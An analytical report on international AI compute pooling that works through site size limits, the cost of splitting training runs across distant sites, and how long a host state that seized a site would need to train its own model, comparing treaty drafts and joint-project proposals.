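# Site size limits and large training jobs when AI compute is pooled among states

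## What a site limit is and what a large training job needs

In a pooled compute regime, several states place AI chips in declared, monitored facilities under common rules. Some authors propose this to restrain AI development. In the plan that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* summarises, two countries move almost all existing chips into licensed data centres, and each may send auditors into the other's. Other authors want states to build AI systems together that none of them could build alone. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that European states and other "bridge powers" outside the United States and China could probably pool enough computing capacity to produce frontier models (models near the best of their day) within a few years, though keeping up after that would probably take much more investment.

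Suppose ten states pool 100,000 top-end chips to train one large model that all of them will share. Each worries that one of the others will some day send police to seize the chips on its own soil and train a model for itself. A country that hosted all the chips could seize all of them, but if each state hosts 10,000, none can seize more than a tenth. However, chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, and they do so far more slowly between ten countries than inside one building.

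In this report, a site is one facility, or a group of adjacent buildings, that the host state (the country where the site is located) could seize in a single action. A site limit is a cap on the computing capacity allowed at one site, and a sanctioned job is a training run that the regime has approved. Lowering the site limit leaves less to seize and forces the ten states to split their sanctioned job into more pieces.

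### Seizure by a host state

Seizure means that the host government takes control of a site and uses its chips in ways the regime has not approved. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that host governments may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations, so a takeover need not involve soldiers and could plausibly begin with a court order. According to Brookings, frontier AI facilities differ from older overseas infrastructure in how much value sits in a single place and how fast losing access to it could become a strategic disadvantage.

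Commentators on existing deals already take the possibility seriously. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* considers what Gulf governments might do if AI became important enough to them, from freezing payments to trying to "seize control of the chips". Large hosts raise the same worry. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches in the project's data centres, in case the United States, the largest member, takes them over. Both discuss hypothetical cases. The one recent event that Brookings describes, Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, was an attack from outside, so it tells us little about how a host would behave.

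Capacity at a single site matters mostly because the number of chips a state holds determines how quickly it can train its own model. A site limit affects little else. Brookings lists model weights, training data and proprietary software among the valuables in such a building, and a thief needs only one copy of these, so a small site that holds a finished model is still worth seizing.

A limit on each site achieves little if one state hosts five sites of 10,000 chips and can seize them all at once. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. That would help the pool run its approved training job, but it would equally help a host state that had seized several sites. A sensible limit therefore has to count all the sites that one government could seize.

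### How long a job takes

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP. The speed of a chip is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with total FLOP because the abbreviations look alike.

Chips differ in speed, so a regime needs a common unit for adding up stocks of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The unit measures only arithmetic speed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory also matters, but judge it less important overall. For a pool spread over ten countries, the more serious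 omission is the links between chips, because two stocks with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ enormously in what their chips can train when working together.

No training run keeps its chips at peak speed. They wait for data, for memory and for each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run actually uses, and with it the length of a job follows:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

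*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research group Epoch AI, assumes a utilisation of 30%. At that rate, the ten states' pool of 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and finishes a job of 10²⁶ FLOP in 39 days, while a single site of 10,000 needs 390 days. The job is large but not extreme. Epoch AI's comparison with Grok 4, the largest run known when Epoch AI wrote, implies that Grok 4 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

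The result is sensitive to assumptions about utilisation and number format. At 50% utilisation the pool would finish in 23 days. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years, also at 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Those times assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so both times double with 16-bit numbers. Anyone who bases a site limit on how long a seizing state would need must first settle the number format.

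### One training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, arranged in layers. Training adjusts them in small, repeated steps. In the forward pass of each step, the chips run a batch of text through the layers in order, and the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word). The chips then measure how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, they work from the last layer to the first and calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. The results form the gradient, which has one entry per parameter. The update then moves each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error.

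Each training step starts from the parameters updated by the previous one, so the steps have to run one after another. Larger batches can reduce the number of steps, but Epoch AI describes a critical batch size beyond which adding text to each batch brings sharply diminishing returns.

Suppose the ten states train a model with 100 layers and a width of 16,384, which is the number of values that represent each token as it passes from layer to layer. A standard design with those dimensions has about 320 billion parameters. Suppose also that each step processes a batch of 63 million tokens, the maximum that Epoch AI reports for DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese model. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A step therefore takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the pool completes in about 4 seconds. The whole job consists of some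 820,000 steps, so any delay that occurs in every step is repeated that many times.

### Bandwidth and latency

The time an exchange takes depends on the link's bandwidth and latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second, and latency is the delay before the first data arrives. The time for a large transfer depends mainly on bandwidth, while the time for a long series of small transfers depends mainly on latency if each has to finish before the next can start.

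Distance affects both. Light in optical fibre covers a kilometre in about 5 microseconds (millionths of a second), according to Epoch AI. The delay is half a microsecond across a 100-metre hall. Over 6,000 km, roughly an ocean crossing, it is 30 milliseconds, or 60,000 times as long. Engineering can't remove this delay because it comes from the speed of light in glass.

Bandwidth depends on money and construction. Engineers can run a short cable to every chip inside a building, but all traffic between cities has to share the existing fibre. According to Epoch AI, one rack of 72 current Nvidia chips has ports for 28.8 terabits (trillion bits) per second of traffic outside the rack, and the transatlantic cable MAREA has a capacity of 200 terabits per second. Seven racks, or about 500 chips, could therefore fill the cable. An ordinary business internet connection is far too slow. At 10 gigabits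 per second, with a latency of 100 milliseconds, it takes just under a second to send the gradient of a 560-million-parameter model, and the ten states' model is nearly 600 times larger.

### Four ways to divide the work

The ten states would have to divide this model among chips even if they were in no hurry, because its parameters alone occupy about 640 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Engineers have four main ways to divide a model, and large runs usually combine several.

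Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across a group of chips. Each chip computes part of the result for every token, and the chips must add their parts together before any of them can continue. In a standard design, this exchange happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, so a model of 100 layers needs 400 exchanges.

Expert parallelism applies only to models in which a layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through just a few of them. Different chips hold different experts. In every such layer, the chips must send each token's values to the chips that hold its experts and then return the results. The backward pass repeats this traffic in reverse. Since the destinations depend on the text, the load is uneven and hard to plan for.

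In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a run of consecutive layers. The first group finishes its layers and passes the token values to the second, and so on. The gradient calculation later runs through the groups in reverse order. Data crosses between groups only where one group's layers end and the next group's begin. The groups need to take about equal time, or the faster ones wait for the slower ones, and this is harder to arrange if the sites differ in size.

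In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then combine their gradients, which is called synchronisation, and all make the same update. They ordinarily synchronise once per step, but low-communication methods let the copies run for many steps in between.

In the next case, half of the pool's chips are on each side of an ocean, 6,000 km apart, and a cable with MAREA's full capacity of 200 terabits per second in each direction is reserved for this job. The table gives rough arithmetic for a single step, assuming two bytes per number and no compression. The row for expert parallelism also assumes a model of the same width and depth with experts in every layer, and tokens that nearly always need at least one expert on the far side.

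| Division | What crosses, and how often | Data each way per step | Time on the cable | Practical distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results for every token, four times per layer | 830 terabytes | 33 seconds | Within a server or rack |
| Expert | Token values to and from experts, four times per layer | 410 terabytes | 17 seconds | Within a rack or building |
| Pipeline | Token values at one boundary, once forward and once back | 2.1 terabytes | 0.08 seconds | Between buildings, perhaps between cities |
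| Data | The gradient, once per step | 0.64 terabytes | 0.03 seconds | Between cities |

The pool needs 4 seconds of computing per training step. With tensor parallelism across the ocean, each step would take at least 33 seconds, even if computing and transmission overlapped perfectly, and each of its 400 exchanges would add 30 milliseconds of latency. With data parallelism, transmission and the latency of one crossing take less than 0.06 seconds in total, which is under 2% of the step.

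These figures make long-distance links look better than they would be in practice, since few projects will ever have a whole ocean cable to themselves. The ranking is more robust than the numbers, and it explains why Epoch AI uses data parallelism between distant data centres and keeps tensor and pipeline parallelism inside each one. Even data parallelism has traditionally been kept within one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that developers have historically relied on a single large data centre, where specialised equipment gives the chips the very high bandwidth that synchronisation has required.

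When a training job is split across size-limited sites using data parallelism, every site that takes part holds a complete copy of the model. A government that seizes its site halfway through the job therefore gets the half-trained model along with the chips. With pipeline parallelism, it would get only some of the model's layers.

The other consequence is that each site must be big enough to hold that copy. In a common set-up, training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including the gradient and the records that guide the update. The ten states' model would need roughly 65 H100s, plus working space, so a limit of 10,000 chips per site would not be an obstacle. Epoch AI also considers a far larger hypothetical model of 72 trillion parameters. By the same arithmetic, one copy of that model would fill more than 14,000 H100s, so sites of 10,000 could not use plain data parallelism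 between them. They would have to split the model across borders or use chips with more memory.

### Site size, job size and splitting loss

Three quantities determine how far the ten states' two aims conflict: site size, job size and the deadline. Site size is the capacity, in H100-equivalents, that one host government could take in a single action. Job size is the total FLOP of the largest run that the pool means to approve. The deadline determines how much of the pool that run needs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs the whole pool to finish in 39 days, but it fits on one site if it can take a little over a year.

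Splitting loss is the extra time, chips or model error that results from dividing a job among sites. Part of it lowers utilisation in the training-time formula, because chips that wait for a distant site do no arithmetic. If every step took 2% longer, the 39-day job would finish less than a day late, and the ten states would lose little by using small sites. If every step took twice as long, they would need 78 days, or 200,000 chips to finish in 39. A state that seizes a site and runs its own job inside it avoids this loss. Splitting loss therefore also reduces the delay factor, which is how many times longer a seized site alone would take than the whole pool to do the same job. Model error is harder to quantify. Copies of the model that synchronise rarely can keep their chips busy and still produce a worse final model, and the training-time formula has no term for that.

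## What treaty drafts and joint-project plans say about site size

Two treaty drafts would put AI chips under common rules to stop almost all large training runs, and two plans for joint projects would do so to train frontier models. Both treaty drafts and one of the project plans give figures for the size of a run, but none of these three limits the size of a site.

### Treaties that ban large runs

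Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a companion treaty with very similar articles.

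Both texts require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, or about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices, to be in a facility that its government has declared and opened to inspectors. The threshold triggers monitoring but does not cap the size of a site, so the owner of a monitored facility may add as many chips as the budget allows.

The threshold of 16 H100s is a compromise. Very few private individuals own that many, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident, and a lower threshold would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. To stop people from evading the threshold by splitting their chips into many small groups, they also count chips as one cluster if the chips "are networked to perform workloads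 together".

Nothing in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would stop a monitored site from growing to a million chips, and its rules on location favour large sites. Article V forbids states to house chips "in so many different locations that it is infeasible to monitor all locations", and the technical body can order a state to consolidate further. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if engineers can secure them and install monitoring, while chips in clusters below 1,000 would move into larger facilities. According to the commentary, consolidated chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. The closest thing to a cap on capacity is a power to limit how many AI chips are made worldwide each year.

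Leaving the largest data centres in place would also preserve the current distribution of computing capacity among countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. These figures reflect who controls the capacity rather than where it is located, and some American-owned chips are abroad, but they suggest that the United States would host most of the monitored capacity.

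The rules for training runs depend on total FLOP. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the coalition. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and both texts ban runs above 10²⁴. Post-training, which is further training of an existing model, has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues require "explicit approval from inspectors representing the U.S. and the PRC", who must be physically present at the training facility. A run split among ten sites would presumably need inspectors at all ten. Article IV of the book's treaty is more lenient. The state reports the run in advance, and the run counts as approved if the treaty's agency has not replied after 30 days, although the agency can extend that deadline.

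A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is small by current standards. DeepSeek v3 took about three times as much, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025. They set the limit low because nobody knows which scale is dangerous and because better algorithms keep reducing the FLOP needed for a given level of capability, historically by a factor of about three each year.

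A ban at this level removes most of the conflict between small sites and large jobs. At 30% utilisation, 1,000 H100s finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days by the training-time formula. The ten states could therefore limit each site to a hundredth of their pool, and every ordinary permitted run would fit within one site, avoiding any loss from splitting. The remaining chips would mostly run existing models for users, which requires much less bandwidth between chips than training does.

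The chips would still exist under the ban, so a host state could still seize them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, 10,000 in 1.2 days and 100 in 117 days, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. A site limit would therefore do little to delay a host state from reaching that threshold unless the sites were tiny. To hold it off for even four months, the ten states would need to limit each site to about 100 chips and spread their pool across 1,000 sites, which would hardly be compatible with Article V. Crossing the threshold would not in itself be a catastrophe, since Scher and colleagues deliberately set it below the level they expect to be dangerous.

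Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that a country could break out of the agreement too quickly for others to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. They are optimistic that strong verification would be enough if governments were also willing to enforce the agreement.

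The draft permits cyber operations, seizure of chip clusters and, as a last resort, military action against a state that tries to build superintelligence. The technical body could also require chips that the coalition's Executive Council can switch off remotely. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters. These rules would do little to restrain a government that took over a building.

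In their commentary on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest that states could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. They also mention mutual kill switches and chips that need regular permission to operate, but include none of the three measures in their provisions on withdrawal. Placing infrastructure in a third country gives the other members some protection against the owner, but they then have to trust the host state.

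Large jobs could also return through exceptions. The technical body that Scher and colleagues propose could approve runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, subject to a veto by the Executive Council. *Article IV* of the book's treaty requires a two-thirds vote of the council for such an exception. Neither text limits how large an exception may be. Scher and colleagues also list the creation of a single AI project under global monitoring as a possible condition for lifting the restrictions. If that project trained large models, its members would face the same problem as the ten states, and they would take over data centres that were sited without considering the risk of seizure.

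### Restrictions on distributed training

A pool of small sites would need distributed training to train large models, and both treaties restrict it. Article VIII of the book's treaty lists "Distributed or decentralized training methods" as restricted research, with no exception for monitored sites. Scher and colleagues' treaty restricts only methods "that would enable ASI development outside of monitored facilities" and methods designed to evade the FLOP thresholds.

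The restriction follows from how the treaties work. Inspectors can police large training runs because these runs need large groups of chips, which are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues note that preventing dangerous training becomes much harder if developers can use many chips scattered in small clusters.

The narrower wording seems to leave room for research on splitting a job among declared sites, but the distinction may be hard to maintain. A method that lets ten monitored sites train together over long-distance links would work equally well for ten hidden ones. The risk depends on how small the sites can be and how slow the links. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would still be detectable from its power use and waste heat, so a method that needs sites of that size and very fast links is of limited use to a cheat. A method that works with 16 chips per site and an office internet connection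 would be far more dangerous to the agreement. A treaty could try to permit the first kind of research and prohibit the second, but neither draft sets a minimum site size or link speed to separate them.

In both treaties, a specialist division sorts restricted research into a controlled category, which can continue under monitoring, and a category that no state may allow. Methods for splitting work among declared sites could fall into the controlled category.

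The pool would also need permission to use its method. Scher and colleagues would restrict runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an official whitelist, and their definition of frontier training methods includes "parallelism strategies", the ways of dividing work among chips. If the whitelist included today's methods but research on better ones stopped, the pool could not reduce the splitting loss that today's methods cause. A regime that may later want to split large jobs therefore has a reason to let some of this research continue under supervision.

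### Plans for training large models jointly

Forethought's proposal, by contrast, would create an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international satellite organisation. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

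The project would pay for training runs "considerably larger (e.g. 3x or 10x larger)" than would otherwise happen. Forethought argues that a decisive lead over competitors would let the project slow down at the most dangerous moments. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A run ten times larger might then be politically very difficult to fund, so the project would ideally start soon. Members would need the project's approval for any run of their own above 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 1,000 times the ceiling in the treaty drafts.

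Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Forethought says the American half would make the project more attractive to Washington, and that electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand there. This is the only figure in these four plans that fixes how much of a pool one country would host. Half is less than today's 75%, but it is still a large share, since a government that seized half the chips would face a delay factor of only about two.

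If the remaining eight countries on the list shared the other half equally, each would host about 6% of the total. However, the draft treaty text places that half in "a Founding Member country or countries", so a single state could host all of it. Forethought's main safeguards against a takeover by the United States are its kill switches and encrypted model weights divided among the founding members. Forethought gives no size for an individual site.

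The pool that Abecassis and colleagues propose for the "bridge powers" would start with facilities Europe already has or is planning. These include the Jupiter supercomputer in Germany (24,000 chips), a French machine planned for 2026, and five EU "Gigafactories" that are meant to have more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. None of these figures is a cap on capacity.

A state that hosts a Gigafactory could seize as many chips there as the ten states' entire pool contains. European governments are choosing the size of these sites for economic reasons, and states that later agree to pool compute would have to accept those sizes or pay to move the chips.

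Abecassis and colleagues worry mainly about outsiders. They accept that the partnership could begin by renting, but want it to minimise its use of chips that are foreign-owned or located in non-member states. Ownership matters because a foreign company might cut off access to a data centre even if it is in a member state. The risk that one member might seize a shared facility plays no part in their case for pooling.

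Their economic argument is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so states can save a great deal by paying for it once together. This explains why partners would combine their budgets, but doesn't show that they could combine their chips. If distant sites can't train one model together, a partnership with five Gigafactories could run five medium-sized jobs, but none larger than a single Gigafactory can handle.

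### A few large sites or many small ones

The first argument for concentrating compute at large sites is that they are easier to inspect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions to govern frontier AI, counts it as an advantage that development "relies on huge, visible, expensive infrastructure". It argues that international governance can therefore focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. This argument depends on the assumption that progress will continue to come largely from greater computing power.

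Large sites have other advantages. A job that fits inside one of them avoids the losses from being split across sites. There are also fewer buildings from which someone could steal a copy of the model.

If the ten states followed this reasoning to its conclusion, they would put all 100,000 chips in one remote facility under an international organisation. Every member would have an off-switch, which would work if any three members used theirs together. Inspectors would have only one building to watch, so they could check what its models are used for as well as what it trains. The existence of any other large group of chips would be a violation. The ten states would also have less reason to race each other, since none would have a large stock of chips at home.

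The pool's security would then depend on the switches and on whoever controls the site. If the host state's soldiers arrived before three members could agree to use the switches, or its engineers found a way around them, the host would have the entire pool and could train as fast as the ten states together. An outside attacker would need to hit only one target. Any three members could also use the switches to stop a run that the other seven wanted to continue. A remote site is also harder to inspect. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

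With ten sites of 10,000 chips each, the failure of one safeguard would do much less damage, and the other nine states would probably still have enough chips to finish the sanctioned job somewhat late. Three host states acting together could still take 30,000 chips, so the members would have to consider which governments might cooperate in a crisis.

Each plan reflects a particular fear. Scher and colleagues are very worried about secret projects, and having a manageable number of declared sites, with no large groups of chips anywhere else, helps guard against them. Forethought worries about the largest member of its proposed project, and Abecassis and colleagues worry about dependence on the United States and China. Ten roughly equal partners who distrust one another have a stronger reason to disperse their chips than the groups in any of these plans.

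The inspection argument is also much weaker when the small sites are still fairly big. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. If 700 sites had 10,000 chips each, they would hold 7 million H100-equivalents, 70 times the ten states' pool. Checking what chips compute may well take more staff per site than accounting for nuclear material, especially at first, when Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access. Even so, ten sites do not look like too many to inspect. At 100 chips per site, the pool would need 1,000 sites, and the difficulty of inspecting them would become a serious objection.

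Training is the bigger obstacle for a pool that wants very large runs. A run ten times the size of Grok 4 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To finish it in 39 days at 30% utilisation, Forethought's project would need 5 million H100-equivalents. If each site were limited to 10,000, 500 sites would have to work on one model.

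## How dividing a job among sites delays a state that seizes one

Training one model across 500 sites would be a heavy burden. Members of a pool would accept it only if small sites delayed a government that seized a site, so they need to know how long the delay would be.

### The delay factor

Suppose that n equal sites finish a job together in time T, and that splitting the job adds a fraction f to the time. In a single building, the same chips would have finished in T/(1 + f). One site has only 1/n of the chips, but it doesn't have to wait for distant partners. Alone, it needs

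time for one site = n × T / (1 + f)

The delay factor is this time divided by T, or n/(1 + f). With ten sites and no splitting loss, it is 10. It falls to about 9.5 if splitting adds 5% to the job's time, the most that Epoch AI allows in its design for a network of American data centres, and to 5 if splitting doubles the time.

A government that seizes k of the pool's n sites can make them work together, but it then has some splitting loss of its own. If that loss is about as large as the pool's, the two cancel out and the delay factor is n/k. When sites differ in size, the factor is roughly the pool's total capacity divided by the seized capacity.

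Suppose the ten states want to train a model the size of Grok 4, with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in 100 days. The waiting times below are illustrative calculations from this example, not published estimates. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a utilisation of about 40%, the job needs about 145,000 chips (or 195,000 at 30%). Each of the ten sites then has 14,500 chips, and one site alone would take about 1,000 days, or 2.7 years.

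A site limit delays a large training run but does not prevent it, because a government that keeps its site running for 1,000 days ends up with the same model.

A state that seizes a site may also settle for a smaller training job. The table shows how long the state would need for jobs of different sizes, ignoring splitting loss.

| What the state holds | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
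|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site (14,500 chips) | 1,000 days | 200 days | 20 days | 2 days |
| Three sites (43,500 chips) | 330 days | 67 days | 7 days | 16 hours |
| Half the pool (72,500 chips) | 200 days | 40 days | 4 days | 10 hours |

A state that seized one site could finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times the size of DeepSeek v3's, in 20 days. To extend that to 1,000 days, the members would have to cut each site to about 290 chips and spread the pool over 500 sites. To choose a sensible site limit, they first have to agree on the smallest model they would fear a single government having.

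The delay factor compares a state with the whole pool, but after a seizure the other members have only the sites that are left. If one state takes one site of ten, the other members can still finish the sanctioned job on the remaining nine in about 111 days, long before the state that seized the site. If it takes half, as the United States could under Forethought's plan, both sides need 200 days, so the site limit gives the other members no lead. They then depend entirely on kill switches and similar safeguards.

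### Better algorithms

The 1,000-day estimate assumes that the model always takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed. If everyone has access to these improvements, the wait gets shorter but the delay factor stays at 10, because the pool speeds up as much as the seized site does. For example, if the training compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a state that seizes its site one year after the members set their limit needs 333 days, and the pool needs 33.

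Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. At the low end, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates to get about 2.5×, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. Its main source concerns the cost of running models, so the figure is only a rough guide to training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites the standard estimate of 3× a year by Ho and colleagues, which covers pre-training (the main phase of training, on large amounts of text) from 2012 to 2023.

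In its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, which includes post-training, MIRI tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level of capability. It found that this minimum fell by 16× to 60× a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. Taking the earlier literature into account as well, MIRI expects a further fall of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

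Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, but describes the evidence as poor. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy too soon to track long-term trends. Some trend lines are based on a handful of models.

The next table applies four of these figures to the 1,000-day wait. A state that seizes its site today can start training at once or first wait for better methods, and the middle column gives the shortest total time, including any wait. At 3× a year, for example, the state finishes soonest if it waits a year and then trains for 333 days.

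| Yearly gain | Total wait after a seizure today | Wait after a seizure one year from now |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 760 days | 400 days |
| 3× | 700 days | 330 days |
| 10× | 450 days | 100 days |
| 20× | 380 days | 50 days |

A state that could improve its methods during a run would finish even sooner, about 460 days after seizing the site if its methods improved 3× a year.

These estimated waits could be too short, because they assume that the state gets every improvement, and a government that has just broken an agreement may lose access to foreign research. Some improvements also help large runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer model designs in experiments and concludes that, for runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, against an earlier estimate of 22,000.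 A state that trains with less compute than the pool might therefore gain less from new methods. How much less is unclear, because a site of 14,500 chips can perform 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, while the experiments, as Epoch AI notes, stopped at 10¹⁸.

Even so, the delay falls by 60% in a year at the lowest of the four figures. If members never update a site limit, it will probably lose most of its value quickly.

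### Models and chips the state already has

The 1,000-day estimate also applies only if the state starts from nothing. If the pool uses data parallelism, a state that seizes its site on day 90 also gets the partly trained model. Its own chips can then finish the pool's remaining ten days of work in 100 days.

Once the sanctioned job is complete and a copy of the model is at the site, a state that seizes the site needs no large training run. It may want to train the model a little further, for example to remove restrictions or adapt it to military work. The treaty drafts would cap such post-training at 10²³ FLOP, which one site performs in about five hours, so a site limit offers almost no protection against it. The limit does restrict how much work the stolen model can do at once, but this protection weakens over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates from the prices of open models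 that algorithmic efficiency in running them improves about threefold a year, so the same chips can do more work each year with a model of given ability.

A state that has no copy of the model may still be able to imitate it through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early and very small language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. At that ratio, the 1,000-day wait would shrink to 30 days. The ratio may not hold for a frontier model, but if a pool lets its members query the finished model freely, each of them can collect outputs that could shorten its wait.

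A state that lacks the pool's methods needs more compute than the final run takes. Developers run many experiments before a large job, and a March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs account for only a minority of spending on research and development compute. If a state had to use as much compute on experiments as on the final run, it would need 2,000 days. The added delay helps the members only if they keep the methods from one another, which would be difficult in a joint project whose engineers come from all ten states.

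The government may also have other chips. If it had hidden 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the smallest stock that foreign intelligence services could probably find, adding them to the seized site would cut the wait from 1,000 days to about 590, plus any time lost by linking the two. Declared chips outside the pool could shorten the wait further. If the state also hosted one of the planned European Gigafactories, which would have 100,000 chips and no site limit, the wait would fall to about 127 days.

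The state could also build new data centres. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for one that draws a gigawatt allows 12 months. A state that doubled its chips one year after the seizure would finish the job in about 680 days instead of 1,000. A long delay therefore depends on the other members' ability to stop more chips from reaching the country, and they would have to do so for longer when the projected delay is longer.

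### The time other states need

How long the delay must be depends on what the other members would do with it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) states the condition for a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader must be able to notice and restart its own programme before the follower catches up.

Gan's example shows why a fixed time limit for responding to a breach can become too long. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Both countries' stocks of chips double every six months during the pause, so the follower needs only 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 after two. An alarm ten months after a breach would be in time if the breach came at the start of the pause, but too late if it came a year later. The numbers are illustrative, and several are judgements by the AI Futures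 Project, the group behind Plan A. In a pool with a fixed site limit, better algorithms would also shorten the time available to respond, even if no site gained any chips.

An open seizure is easier to notice than a secret programme, since inspectors lose access and the site stops contributing to the sanctioned job. Most of the members' delay would then come from deciding on a response and carrying it out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which covers chips that help states check compliance, argues that if verification is close to real time, a violator would have to complete its decisive action extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. A single site could run a finished model in a few hours, but it could not complete any job in the first table larger than 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

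A host government might instead let inspectors stay and try to hide an unapproved job among approved ones. In Gan's model, the detection rate needed to deter cheating is inversely proportional to the time available for a response. Halving the size of each site would double the time the hidden job takes and so roughly halve the detection rate needed at each site, but the members would have twice as many sites to monitor.

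Published proposals for the length of the delay range from months to years. Finke recommends that a state leaving an agreement give four months' notice. He considers a case in which a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build, and the signatories need time to stay ahead of it. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a delay of two to three years. Its model is the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The post argues that institutions need about a year to react, and that AI progress is so hard to predict that a limit meant to last three years might last only one.

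The post measures the time to get from the strongest permitted model to gravely dangerous capabilities, which may involve research as well as a training run, but the comparison is still useful. With ten sites and today's methods, a state that seizes one site needs 2.7 years to repeat the largest sanctioned job, which falls within the post's range. A state with half the pool needs 200 days, which is longer than Finke's four months but shorter than a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP at one site takes 20 days, which is shorter than both. If algorithms improve tenfold in a year, one site could then repeat the largest job in 100 days instead of 1,000, which is also shorter than both.

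Missing the deadline does not necessarily mean defeat. In Gan's example, a follower overtakes the leader during the leader's 36-month pause. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, because its research is much faster once it restarts. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if it is itself dangerous, for instance because the follower can use it for an attack. The members of a pool would have to judge whether a temporary lead with the model they fear would be dangerous.

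### Fixed and proportional limits

Members can write a site limit as a number of chips or as a share of the pool. In a pool of 145,000 chips, a limit of 14,500 per site is the same as a limit of 10%, but the two diverge as soon as the sanctioned jobs grow.

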